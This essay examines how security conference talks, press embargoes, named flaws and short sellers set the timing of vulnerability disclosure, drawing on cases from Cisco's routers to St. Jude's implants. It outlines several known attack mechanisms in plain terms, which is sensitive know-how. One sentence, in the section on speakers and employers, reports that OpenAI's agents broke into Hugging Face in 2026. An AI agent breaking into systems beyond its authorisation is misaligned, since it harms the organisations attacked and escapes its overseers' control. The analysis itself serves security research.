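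The KRACK case of 2017 shows why authors might want an embargo on a paper's title. Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, found that an attacker within radio range could make a device reuse an encryption key in WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all Wi-Fi. The flaw was in the standard itself, so almost every maker of phones, laptops and routers had to fix it.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
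|---|---|
| 19 May | Vanhoef submits the paper for review |
| 14–15 July | Vanhoef notifies the first vendors, including OpenBSD |
| 28 August | CERT/CC notifies vendors widely |
| 30 August | OpenBSD releases its fix without explaining it |
| 16 October | The embargo ends and the paper becomes public |
| 1 November | Slot for the talk at CCS, an academic security conference |

*Key Reinstallation Attacks: Forcing Nonce Reuse in WPA2* was with reviewers for eight weeks before any vendor heard of the flaw. The embargo ended 16 days before the talk at CCS, so the conference didn't set the publication date. But the conference programme listed the paper's title, and people on Twitter noticed it before the embargo ended. In a story at the time, *WPA2 security in trouble as KRACK Belgian boffins tease key reinstallation bug*, The Register inferred from the title that the attack was on the handshake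 in which devices agree on encryption keys. It also pointed to a slide from an earlier Black Hat talk that showed which part of the handshake was involved, so an expert with the title and the slide would have known where to look.

OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security, had also revealed information by releasing a patch early, and people still disagreed about who was at fault. In Vanhoef's account, quoted in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (Cuza, 2017), the project's leader, Theo de Raadt, complained that it was "very discouraging" for volunteers to write a fix and then wait a month to release it. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD patch silently. He later called this a bad decision because others could have rediscovered the flaw by reading the patch, and he said OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

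Fichtner (2017) objected on the same mailing list that OpenBSD had released its patch on 30 August and that the original plan was to publish around the end of August anyway. The two accounts are compatible. OpenBSD kept roughly to the original date, but its patch ended up being early because the other vendors needed until October. OpenBSD users were safer during the 47 days in between, but everyone else was at risk if an attacker worked out the flaw from the patch. Neither account mentions an attacker doing so.

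In his slides for a later talk, *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef weighs the risk of a leak against the time vendors need and advises setting a clear deadline. The first KRACK deadline was only tentative, which caused much of the trouble with OpenBSD.

### How much lands in one week

Semgrep counted 874 sessions at DEF CON in 2025 and another 249 talks at Black Hat and BSidesLV the same week. It sorted 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 into the same 27 topics. AI was the leading topic in 2025, and its share of talks rose by ten percentage points in 2026. At DEF CON in 2025, AI was a main theme of 105 talks, or 11 percent.

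Talks that combined AI with attack language rose from 23 to 47, while those that combined it with defence language fell from 19 to 17. These counts are small and depend on the words speakers chose. For 2026, Semgrep had only titles and abstracts, which it describes as pitches. Semgrep also sells security tools and sponsored all three events.

The number of conference talks doesn't measure disclosures, since many talks reveal no new flaw and others discuss flaws that vendors fixed months ago. More findings probably come out in early August than in an ordinary week, but there appears to be no published weekly count of disclosures to check this against. Such a count would have to allow for Microsoft's monthly updates, which produce a cluster of disclosures every month. The August 2026 update came out on the 11th. If disclosures do cluster around the conferences, the people who install patches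 have more work that week without more time to do it.

### What speakers and employers gain

Black Hat pays little directly for a talk. In 2021, a team of speakers received $1,000, conference passes, one economy flight and three hotel nights. Pwn2Own pays far more. Contestants in Berlin won $1,298,250 for 47 vulnerabilities, or about $27,600 per vulnerability. Black Hat speakers mostly gain a reputation among potential employers and customers, in an audience whose passes cost $2,495 to $3,399 in 2026.

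Employers gain from the same audience, and Black Hat tries to limit how much. In its 2021 call, it rejected product pitches and proposals from PR firms, and allowed the employer's logo on two slides. On its 2026 form, it asks whether the employer sells something related to the talk and how the speaker will stay neutral. The form also has an optional box for a PR representative to copy in on correspondence. Companies that want fewer restrictions can buy a session. The 2026 Las Vegas programme listed over 120 sponsored sessions and gave the number of reviewed talks as at least 100. Semgrep observes that some vendors use research to show things breaking so that they can sell the protection.

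Organisers can make an exception to their deadlines for a big enough story. The call for talks had been closed for about four months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI staff still gave a keynote about it in August. An ordinary researcher who found a flaw that July would have had to wait for another conference or publish without a conference talk.

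## Disputes over conference talks, 2005 to 2015

Companies have sometimes tried to stop a researcher's talk, and the lawsuits left unusually good records of who knew what and when. Three of the five cases below went to court. The other two involved a leak and a car recall.

| Case | Vendor told | Fix available | Planned talk | Details public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco routers | Before the talk, date unclear | Before the talk, date unclear | 27 July 2005 | 27 July 2005 |
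| DNS | March 2008 | 8 July 2008 | 6 August 2008 | 21 July 2008 |
| Boston fare cards | 5 August 2008 | None before the talk | 10 August 2008 | 8 August 2008, in court papers |
| Megamos car keys | November 2012 | Partial, date unclear | August 2013 | August 2015 |
| Jeep | October 2014 | 16 July 2015 | 5 August 2015 | 21 July 2015 in outline, August in full |

### Cisco's routers, 2005

Most of the internet's routers ran Cisco's operating system, IOS. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), had worked out how an attacker could run code on one of them remotely. The technique was new, but according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*, he demonstrated it with a known vulnerability that Cisco had already fixed.

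Out-Law reports that ISS originally backed the talk. In an interview that Schneier quotes in *More Lynn/Cisco Information*, Lynn said Cisco became nervous when it saw the talk listed. ISS cancelled it on Monday 25 July. Cisco made the organisers physically remove Lynn's notes from the conference proceedings, according to eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* (2005). On Wednesday Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway, and Cisco asked a federal court for a restraining order the same day. By Thursday the parties had settled. Lynn and Black Hat accepted a permanent injunction against discussing the material further, and iTnews' *Cisco researcher quits to expose critical IOS flaws* adds that Lynn had to return any decompiled Cisco code.

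Cisco argued that Lynn had obtained its proprietary information illegally. In Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), the company said it had not acted because someone had identified a flaw, but because of how Lynn and Black Hat had chosen to handle it. Lynn's defence, as quoted by Schneier (2005), in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, was that he owed it to the country and its critical infrastructure. (He also ended the talk by showing the audience his résumé and asking for a job.)

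Less than a day after the injunction, a PDF of the slides was on several popular websites and mailing lists, and the lawsuit gave people a reason to look for it. Tech Monitor (2005) found that the PDF included text Lynn had chosen to leave out on stage, such as the names of code strings that would make the work easier to repeat. Router owners learned that old versions of IOS were more dangerous than they had thought, but it is unknown how many updated.

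A fix existed, so the details would have been due even under a deadline not tied to a conference. The conference made the decision to withhold them more visible. If ISS had let a private deadline pass, few outsiders would have noticed, but everyone at Black Hat could see that pages were missing from the proceedings. Cisco also knew from the printed programme exactly when and where to intervene.

### The DNS flaw, 2008

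The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address computers use. A server called a resolver looks up the address by sending a question with an ID number, and it accepts the first answer with the same number. There are only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker who sends many forged answers will occasionally guess right before the real answer arrives. Experts had long known this, but the risk seemed tolerable because the resolver stored the real answer after a failed attempt, and the attacker had to wait for it to expire before trying again.

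Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to avoid waiting for the resolver's stored answer to expire. The attacker asks for a new made-up name each time, such as aaa.example.com, then aab.example.com, so the resolver never has a stored answer. Each forged reply also includes a false address for the server responsible for the whole domain. The attacker can keep trying until the resolver accepts one, and can then send everyone who uses that resolver to a fake version of the site.

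Many vendors' products had the flaw, so the vendors had to prepare patches in secret and release them together. The first contact with CERT was on 19 March, and the patches came out on 8 July, 111 days later. The patches made resolvers send each question from a random port, so a forger had to guess two numbers instead of one. Edge (2008) notes that this made the attack much harder but not impossible. Kaminsky withheld the details until his Black Hat talk on 6 August to give people time to patch, and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly.

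The secret lasted 13 days, until 21 July, when Halvar Flake, a reverse engineer, posted a guess at the flaw. Matasano, a security firm that had learned the details from Kaminsky, then published an explanation and quickly removed it, but copies were already circulating. Matasano's post, preserved in *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008), credits Flake with figuring out the flaw. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), sent to a mailing list that day, called his guess close but incomplete and said Matasano had filled in the rest. Matasano's founder, Thomas Ptacek, apologised. He said the firm had written the post in case someone else revealed the flaw and had published it by accident, according to Linux Journal's *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild*.

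The secrecy helped cause the leak. Linux Journal reports that many researchers, including Ptacek, had dismissed Kaminsky as a publicity seeker with an old bug. According to Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*, he then shared the details with a few experts to restore his credibility, and the leak came from one of them.

By 23 July, 14 days before the talk, Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing attacks, had a working exploit. Many servers were still unpatched. CircleID quotes Neal Krawetz, a security consultant who tested 60 DNS servers and found more than half vulnerable. His sample was small, but it suggests that two weeks had not been enough time to patch.

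A strict 90-day deadline would have been worse here because, counting from 19 March, it would have ended on 17 June, three weeks before the patches were ready. Under Project Zero's current practice of waiting 30 days after a fix, the details would have come out on 7 August, one day after the talk, so Black Hat barely changed the planned date.

The planned talk may still have changed how people behaved beforehand. Announcing that details will be revealed later encourages people to guess them, although the release of patches for so many DNS products on one day would have done that anyway. The talk also gave some people a reason to wait. In Rapid7's *BailiWicked* (2008), one of the exploit's publishers recalls being content to wait for Black Hat, partly because they lacked time and details, until public speculation came close to the answer.

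### Boston's fare cards, 2008

Four days after Kaminsky's talk, MIT students Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa were due to speak at DEF CON about ways they had found to ride the Boston subway without paying. One method needed only a magnetic card writer. In their talk description, they advertised "free subway rides for life," live demonstrations and free software tools.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the subway, heard about the talk and met the students on 5 August. The Digital Media Law Project reports that the students agreed to write a three-page summary of the flaws and toned down the description. The MBTA sued on Friday 8 August, arguing in its motion (MBTA, 2008) that the talk would cause irreparable harm. A judge ordered the students on Saturday not to give the talk, but attendees already had the slides.

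The parties disagreed about what the MBTA had asked for. The MBTA suggested that the students had refused to hand over their slides. In a filing in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008), the students responded with a statement from the only MBTA representative who had spoken to them. He had requested only a summary, due on 18 August, eight days after the talk. This makes the MBTA's alarm on 8 August harder to understand, unless its lawyers and the representative had very different views of the problem.

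The lawsuit also made the attack public, because the MBTA's court filings contained enough detail to repeat it, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. The MBTA told the court that it would need five months and asked for a time-limited injunction, but a federal judge dissolved the order on 19 August. The students' lawyers, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called this a victory for free speech.

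The conference date made the MBTA dispute worse. The MBTA had five days between the meeting and the talk, while a 90-day deadline starting at the meeting would have run until 3 November. Ninety days would still have been less than the five months the MBTA wanted, but the agency would not have had to find a judge on a Saturday.

The usual argument for a deadline is also weak here, because the flaw did not endanger passengers and the MBTA itself would bear the lost fares.

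### Car keys in an English court, 2013 to 2015

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found ways to recover the 96-bit secret key of a widely used chip called Megamos Crypto. They reported the flaws to the chip's maker, EM, in November 2012. USENIX Security accepted their paper for its August 2013 conference.

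Volkswagen, which used the chip, learned of the paper on 23 May 2013 and sued in the English High Court. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a ban that lasts until a full trial. The ban covered only key sections of the paper, but these included the secret algorithm, which the authors needed to explain the main flaw.

Much of the argument was about where the algorithm came from. The researchers had extracted it from the software of Tango Programmer, a €1,000 tool for making replacement car keys. Taking the chip apart instead would have cost about €50,000. The judge thought that the tool's maker had probably misused a trade secret and that the researchers should have realised this. He was also concerned that publication would help car thieves. He criticised the researchers for refusing to wait longer and called their talk of responsible disclosure a self-justification.

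Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson wrote a critique of the judgment, which barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. They argued that the judge had misunderstood responsible disclosure, which in their account includes setting a publication date at the start and keeping to it. Researchers typically allowed six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and the researchers in this case had allowed nine months. Carolina and Paterson also pointed out that other people could get the algorithm by fairly accessible means. They were surely right about researchers' practice, but a court does not have to adopt researchers' customs, particularly when the product is already in cars that are hard to update.

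Verdult still spoke at the 2013 conference but left out the technical core. The authors also posted a notice of the injunction with a cryptographic hash of the finished paper, a kind of fingerprint that would later let them prove what it had contained. USENIX published the paper in 2015, and Verdult and Garcia presented it on 12 August. In the foreword, *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*, King and Henderson (2015) said that the paper was still important two years later.

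Car owners got little from the delay. In a passage of the paper quoted by SOLV (2015), the authors wrote that they understood measures had been taken against two of the attacks, which exploited badly configured chips, but the weakness in the algorithm was part of the chip's design. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) suggested precautions that knowledgeable users could take against some of the attacks. If the authors already knew of these precautions in 2013, the injunction may have kept the advice from owners for two years.

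With a 90-day deadline, the paper would have come out by the end of February 2013, nearly three months before Volkswagen heard of it. Waiting for the conference gave Volkswagen time to go to court, which hurt the researchers. Whether the wait also hurt car owners is less clear, because publishing in February would have surprised a carmaker that might have been able to help them. The failure to tell Volkswagen wasn't the researchers' fault, as the judge accepted, but neither a deadline nor a conference date solves the problem of a supplier not passing on a warning.

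### The Jeep on the highway, 2015

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its touchscreen radio, which was connected to Sprint's mobile network. An open port on the radio led to a service that had full access to the system and required no password. eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) reports that four lines of code were enough to run a command on the radio.

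Reaching the steering and brakes was harder. A second chip in the radio could send messages to the rest of the car, but only those on a mostly fixed list. Miller and Valasek replaced that chip's software with a version that would send any message they chose.

The dates below come from their paper (IOActive, 2015), the manufacturer's chronology (FCA US, 2015) and the US road safety regulator's *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2015).

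| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside security test shows Fiat Chrysler the open port |
| July 2014 | The company starts building 2015 models with the port closed |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report the exposed service |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send messages to the car's controls, and announce their Black Hat talk |
| May 2015 | They report that the attack works over the mobile network |
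| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells the regulator |
| 16 July 2015 | It releases an update for cars already sold |
| 20 July 2015 | The regulator receives the researchers' report |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes its story, and the regulator asks for a recall |
| 22–24 July 2015 | Sprint blocks the port (the sources give different days), and Fiat Chrysler recalls about 1.4 million vehicles |
| 5 August 2015 | Miller and Valasek give their talk |

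For the *Wired* story, the researchers disabled a Jeep's transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) reports that Fiat Chrysler had already notified owners of an update to improve security but had not explained that hackers could control the car. Owners had to copy the update to a USB drive or visit a dealer.

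Fiat Chrysler maintained that the flaw was not a safety defect, which it would have had to report within five days. It also objected to the planned talk, telling Claims Journal (2015) that it opposed "how-to" information that could help criminals. FCA US's *Unhacking the hack* (2015) correctly notes that the update came before the demonstration, but the company had known about the Black Hat talk since March. It also told Claims Journal that it contacted the regulator after learning of the plan to publicise the flaw at Black Hat. In Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller said everything was happening at once because of the talk.

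A 90-day publication deadline alone might have produced the same update. If counted from the October report, it would have ended in January 2015, before the researchers had shown that they could control the car. If counted from the May report of access over the mobile network, it would have ended between 30 July and 29 August, around the time of Black Hat.

The magazine story is harder to replace with a deadline. The regulator requested the recall on the day the story appeared, though it had received the researchers' report the day before and may have acted on that. Sprint's block protected drivers the most because it stopped long-range attacks without requiring owners to do anything. By the time of the talk, an attacker had to be close to an unpatched car. Telling the public about the danger in July and explaining the method in August worked well here, but only because Sprint could block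 the port within days.

The recall probably reached far more people than a notice about a download would have. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38 percent, as dealt with as of October 2015. The share rose to 68 percent by the following January and 99 percent by July 2017. These totals include vehicles that needed no repair. Fiat Chrysler wouldn't tell Levin how many owners had received the original update, so there is no figure for comparison.

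### How far five famous cases go

In four of the cases, the organization responded after learning that someone was about to speak or publish. Cisco saw a listing, the MBTA and Volkswagen heard about coming presentations, and Fiat Chrysler went to the regulator because of Black Hat. An approaching date seems to get the attention of people who can overrule the engineers. But three of the four organizations went to court, and only Fiat Chrysler responded mainly with repairs, so these cases only weakly support the idea that a booked talk speeds up a fix.

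Cisco and the MBTA went to court to suppress talks when other people already had the material, and both drew more attention to it. Volkswagen got its injunction about seven weeks before the conference and kept the key sections out of print for two years. On this evidence, a company that learns of a talk early has a better chance of stopping it, which gives researchers a reason to say nothing until the last moment. The MBTA case shows that such a delay can cause serious problems for the people who have to fix the flaw.

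These five disputes don't show how often conference talks help or harm users, because they are famous only because something went wrong or the target was alarming. Speakers rarely make the news when they report a flaw and wait for the fix before explaining it, or when they drop a talk after a private letter from a lawyer, so the missing cases could make conferences look either better or worse. A fair test would take every talk at one conference that revealed a new flaw, and record when the vendor learned of it, when the fix came out and when attacks began. It would also need some measure of harm to users. The only such evidence in these five cases is a recall count and one consultant's check of 60 servers.

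## How press embargoes, named flaws and markets set the date

Press coverage of a finding can appear on a different date from the conference talk. *Wired*, for example, published its Jeep story 15 days before the researchers' talk. Finders who want wide coverage usually arrange it in advance, under a press embargo.

### How finders place a story

A press embargo starts when the finder, or more often a PR person at the finder's employer, tells a reporter that a widely used product has a serious flaw and offers the details early if the reporter agrees not to publish before a set hour. The reporter has to agree before seeing the details, because a reporter who has promised nothing is free to publish them. Reporters who accept get a draft paper or a briefing, often several days ahead, and can ask outside experts whether the claim holds up.

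Journalists also ask the vendor for comment. The finder should have told the vendor about the flaw months earlier, but if not, the vendor may first learn of it from a journalist's email, with a few hours to reply. The articles, the vendor's advisory and the finder's website all appear at the agreed hour. These days the website often gives the flaw a name and a logo.

A press embargo gives reporters time to prepare and gives the finder all its coverage at once. It also lets the vendor get its statement and a link to the fix into the first articles. Readers probably get better articles too, if a fix is available.

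A press embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. A reporter who works the story out from public material is free to publish at any time, and once one outlet publishes, the finder normally releases the others from the embargo. The story comes out at the agreed hour or at the first leak, whichever is earlier. If each of 10 organisations had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent. With 50 organisations it would be 64 percent.

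### Heartbleed gets a name

OpenSSL is a free software library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message, stating the message's length, and asking for it back. Vulnerable versions did not check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

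Most of the dates below come from Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a measurement study from 2014.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
| 31 March | CloudFlare, a web security company, learns of it privately |
| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 3 April | Codenomicon, a security company with Finnish offices, tells Finland's cyber security centre |
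| 5 April | Codenomicon registers heartbleed.com |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes within about three hours |
| 9 April | Planned publication date |

Ossi Herrala, a developer at Codenomicon, thought of the name Heartbleed on Saturday 5 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How and why the 'Heartbleed' bug got its name* (2014). The company bought the web address from people who had used it for song lyrics, drew a bleeding heart and wrote a list of questions and answers. Its chief executive acknowledged the commercial benefit in a Guardian article, *Heartbleed*: "We've obviously got a lot more name recognition than we did before."

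The order of events annoyed some people. In the mailing-list thread *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, Zalewski (2014) found it "somewhat perplexing" that Codenomicon had time to register a vanity domain two days before anyone on its side told OpenSSL. He worked at Google, which had found the flaw first. Sovanto's slides, *Heartbleed* (2014), give the Finnish centre's account. Codenomicon reported the flaw to the centre on the day it found it, and the centre's staff spent four days reproducing the attack and preparing material before they contacted OpenSSL. They thought a name and a plain-language page would meet the public's need for information. The centre was therefore responsible for most of the delay, which did less harm than it might have because OpenSSL already knew about the flaw.

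OpenSSL published two days early because a second group had reported the same flaw, not because of the name. On the same mailing list, Seifried (2014), of Red Hat, suspected OpenSSL had reasoned that attackers probably had a working method if two groups already did. Sovanto adds that the OpenSSL team already feared a leak. Cisco, Juniper and Ubuntu had no warning. The first probes reached the Finnish centre's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) about two hours after publication.

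Two more days of secrecy would probably have been safe, though OpenSSL couldn't have known that on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues later searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks from before the disclosure.

Oddly, two teams found a two-year-old flaw within two weeks of each other. Sovanto's explanation is that news of flaws in similar code from Apple and GnuTLS earlier that year had sent researchers looking in the same places. If he is right, a big story about one flaw shortens the time related flaws stay secret, and an average rediscovery rate will be too low for the weeks after the story.

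### Meltdown and Spectre: seven months, less a week

Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results of a wrong guess, but the work leaves traces that a program can use to reconstruct data it isn't allowed to read. Meltdown and Spectre were attacks that did this on most of the world's computers. According to Communications of the ACM, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero privately alerted Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. A standard 90-day deadline would have expired around the end of August, well before the fixes were ready.

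Other researchers found the flaws in the meantime. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) describes how a team at Graz University of Technology finished an exploit on 3 December, emailed Intel immediately, and learned nine days later that Intel already knew.

Linux developers write code in public, so they couldn't keep their work private as the chip companies could. To block Meltdown, they had to separate the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, from that of ordinary programs. The change was large and slowed computers down, yet the developers were rushing it through without a convincing public reason. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought it looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline." Just after Christmas, an AMD developer submitted a patch to exempt AMD's chips, with a comment explaining why they didn't need the change. Ars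 Technica, as quoted in a forum post on TechPowerUp, judged that he came very close to revealing the flaw.

The Register published its story on 2 January. Google (2018) released its own account the next day, six days earlier than planned, citing press reports and growing speculation. According to *Amid chip flap, Intel scurries to combat ‘inaccurate media reports’*, published by Ragan, a trade publisher for PR people, The Register pre-empted a coordinated press release. There is no sign that The Register had agreed to wait for the release.

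Schneier warns in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that such leaks and rumours give attackers more chances before people have protected their systems. His warning fits those six days, but the clues had been in public code for weeks. An attacker capable of using Meltdown could probably read a Linux patch, so the story mainly informed people who couldn't read one.

Some people who would have to respond had also been left out of the long secret. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* cites letters to Congress in which technology companies complained that Intel had not warned the US government's computer emergency team in advance.

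### EFAIL: a warning before the details

EFAIL was an attack on encrypted email. An attacker who had a copy of an encrypted message could wrap it in web code and send it back to the victim. Some mail programs would decrypt the message and then send the text to the attacker's server while trying to load what looked like an image. The German and Belgian researchers who discovered this had told the makers of mail programs months earlier, but several programs still had no complete fix in May 2018.

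Early on 14 May, one of the researchers announced on Twitter that they would publish critical flaws in PGP and S/MIME, the two main email encryption standards, at 07:00 UTC the next day. At about the same time, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned people to turn off tools that decrypt PGP mail automatically. Within hours, people were working out the attack in public. The researchers said someone had broken their embargo, and they released the paper that day.

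The developers of GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, objected that the fault was in mail programs that mishandled decryption errors and loaded remote content. They had a good point about one of the two types of attack, but the standards had also left room for the other, and where the fault was made little difference to people using an affected program.

Someone guessed the details of Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw 13 days after his warning, but he had been able to point people to a patch. People who followed the EFAIL warning had to give up a feature they relied on, without enough information to judge whether they needed to. The advice was useful to people who could switch to an encrypted messaging app, but those who sent unencrypted email instead were worse off. Publishing the warning and the paper together on 15 May would have avoided most of the confusion, and users would have been warned only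 one day later.

Heartbleed, Meltdown and EFAIL all became public ahead of schedule, but only by one to six days. Leaks may tend to come late in an embargo because more people know about the flaw by then and the fixes are starting to become visible. However, these are famous cases, and a flaw that leaked after a week might never have been given a website and a planned date.

### Whether publicity gets flaws fixed

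Arranging publicity for a flaw is easier to defend if it makes people patch, and the best data on this come from Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24 to 55 percent of popular websites using encryption were vulnerable at first. Two days after disclosure, 11 percent were still vulnerable, and all of the 500 most visited sites had fixed the flaw.

To judge how fast that was, the researchers compared it with the response to a 2008 flaw in Debian, a version of Linux, that had made encryption keys easy to guess. They treated servers sharing a certificate as one owner and compared about 100,900 owners for Heartbleed with about 41,200 for Debian. Owners affected by Heartbleed patched somewhat faster. The researchers think publicity helped, but say the causes are hard to separate. Their Heartbleed scans began two days after the disclosure, so the comparison leaves out the first rush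 to patch.

Three weeks after the disclosure, the same team contacted the operators of about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that the second group could serve as a control. Notification increased patching by 47 percent, even though Heartbleed had already been on television for weeks. Publicity also worked better for patching than for the harder step of replacing certificates. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10 percent replaced their certificates within a month, although attackers might have stolen the keys, and 14 percent of those replacements reused the old key.

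Other comparisons are weaker.

- The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015) reports figures from Secunia, a vulnerability management firm. Vendors patched 600 products within 40 days of Heartbleed, but only 75 of at least 200 within about a month of a comparable OpenSSL flaw that August. Secunia blamed the lack of noise. However, vendors patched 800 products after a June flaw that also had less publicity than Heartbleed, which doesn't fit that explanation well.
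- Cran (2020), in *Examining Remediation Behavior for CVE-2020-0601*, looked at a random selection of hundreds of customers of Kenna, a security company. They closed half their cases of a heavily publicised Windows flaw in 18 days, against a usual 37. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and urged people to patch it. Windows fixes also arrive in monthly bundles, and Cran doesn't know whether customers singled this one out.
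- IBM argues that Heartbleed's name did not raise the patch rate, because just over half of affected servers had the fix after two months, only slightly different from an unbranded flaw it used for comparison. The scans by Durumeric and colleagues imply a better result. The share of all encrypted web servers that were vulnerable fell from 6.0 percent on 9 April to 1.9 percent on 4 June, a drop of about two thirds, and that leaves out everyone who patched in the first two days.

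Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) quotes a security tester who rarely found Heartbleed or other branded flaws any more, but still found "boring old" MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time. Both of those flaws were well known, however. Attackers used MS17-010 in the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, one of the most widely reported of the decade, and the Conficker worm had already made MS08-067 notorious.

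News coverage can reach people who never read a security advisory. Pew Research Center (2014) surveyed 1,501 American adults about two weeks after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a programming error. Sixty percent had heard of it, and 39 percent of internet users said they had changed passwords or closed accounts because of it. The second figure is self-reported, so it may include some people who meant to change a password but didn't.

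News coverage also interrupts other work. Tenable's *Stop the Presses*, which draws on interviews with security managers and analysts, reports that most had seen news stories disrupt their normal operations. With Meltdown and Spectre, executives pressed their staff to patch quickly while patches were arriving slowly and some caused problems. Help Net Security's *How mainstream media coverage affects vulnerability management* adds that many teams decided to install patches more slowly afterward. None of these studies measured what happened to the less famous flaws that people put aside to deal with the famous one, so the overall effect on security is unknown. The Heartbleed data suggest to me that, in general, publicity speeds up the first response to a severe flaw but has much less effect on those who haven't patched by then.

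### Neutral names

CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* states that a branded vulnerability is no more dangerous in technical terms than an unbranded one. But branding draws attention, which can force vendors to move people from other cases. CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether this is good or bad for security.

In 2020, CERT/CC researcher Leigh Metcalf proposed that a program called Vulnonym give each new CVE record a neutral name made of an adjective and a noun. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* quotes her complaint that discoverers often use sensational names to get more visibility. She argued that people need something easier to remember than a number, but that the name shouldn't suggest how severe the flaw is.

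Badlock is the usual example of what she was worried about. Its promoters published a name and a logo about three weeks before the patches came out in April 2016. The flaw needed fixing but was much less serious than the campaign implied, and Red Hat recalls a quick backlash. The campaign also gave anyone who wanted to attack the affected file-sharing software three weeks' notice of where to look.

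The reply to CERT/CC is that attention helps get flaws fixed. In *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, Miessler says that a flaw with marketing gets management's attention and becomes a priority, though he finds it troubling that anyone needs marketing to do something so obvious. Heartbleed suggests that attention can help beyond a single patch. Virus Bulletin's *A week of Heartbleed* (2014) describes how the flaw drew attention to large organisations that used OpenSSL without paying for code audits, and by that October Sovanto listed new funding and full-time employees for the project. Heartbleed affected so much of the web that it might have had the same result if it had been known only as CVE-2014-0160, but it probably wouldn't have made the evening news.

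Neutral names also become hard to remember when every flaw has one. With more than 100,000 CVE records in 2026, a name made of two random words is not much easier to remember than a number.

### When a falling share price pays

News of a flaw can also affect the vendor's share price. In *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal collected vulnerability reports from leading national newspapers and industry sources. They then ran an event study, comparing each vendor's share price movement around the announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. The share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, a summary of the study, puts the average loss at $0.86 billion per vulnerability. Together, these figures imply an average company value of about $143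 billion, so the sample must lean heavily towards very large companies. Because the flaws came from news reports, the study can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of its coverage.

In their fuller write-up, Wattal and Telang find that the vendor's share price falls further when the flaw is severe and when no patch is available on the day of disclosure. This gives vendors a reason to have a patch ready. But a short seller, who borrows shares and sells them hoping to buy them back for less, should make more by publishing before the patch. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) reports a McAfee researcher's warning that an investor could manipulate disclosure for profit.

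On 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm openly betting against St. Jude Medical's shares, published a report claiming that attackers could crash the company's implanted heart devices or drain their batteries. The research came from MedSec, a small security company that had not told St. Jude about its findings and whose pay depended partly on the profits from the trade. St. Jude's shares fell about 5 percent that day. Abbott had agreed to buy St. Jude for $25 billion, and a short seller could profit more by raising doubts about the purchase before it closed than after.

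The report's findings were partly right. Within a week, researchers at the University of Michigan pointed out that the error messages it offered as evidence of a crash can also appear when a working device has no leads attached. But on 9 January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that an attacker could reach the implants through St. Jude's home transmitter and drain the battery or trigger inappropriate shocks. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed. St. Jude released a fix for the transmitter the same day, 137 days after the report.

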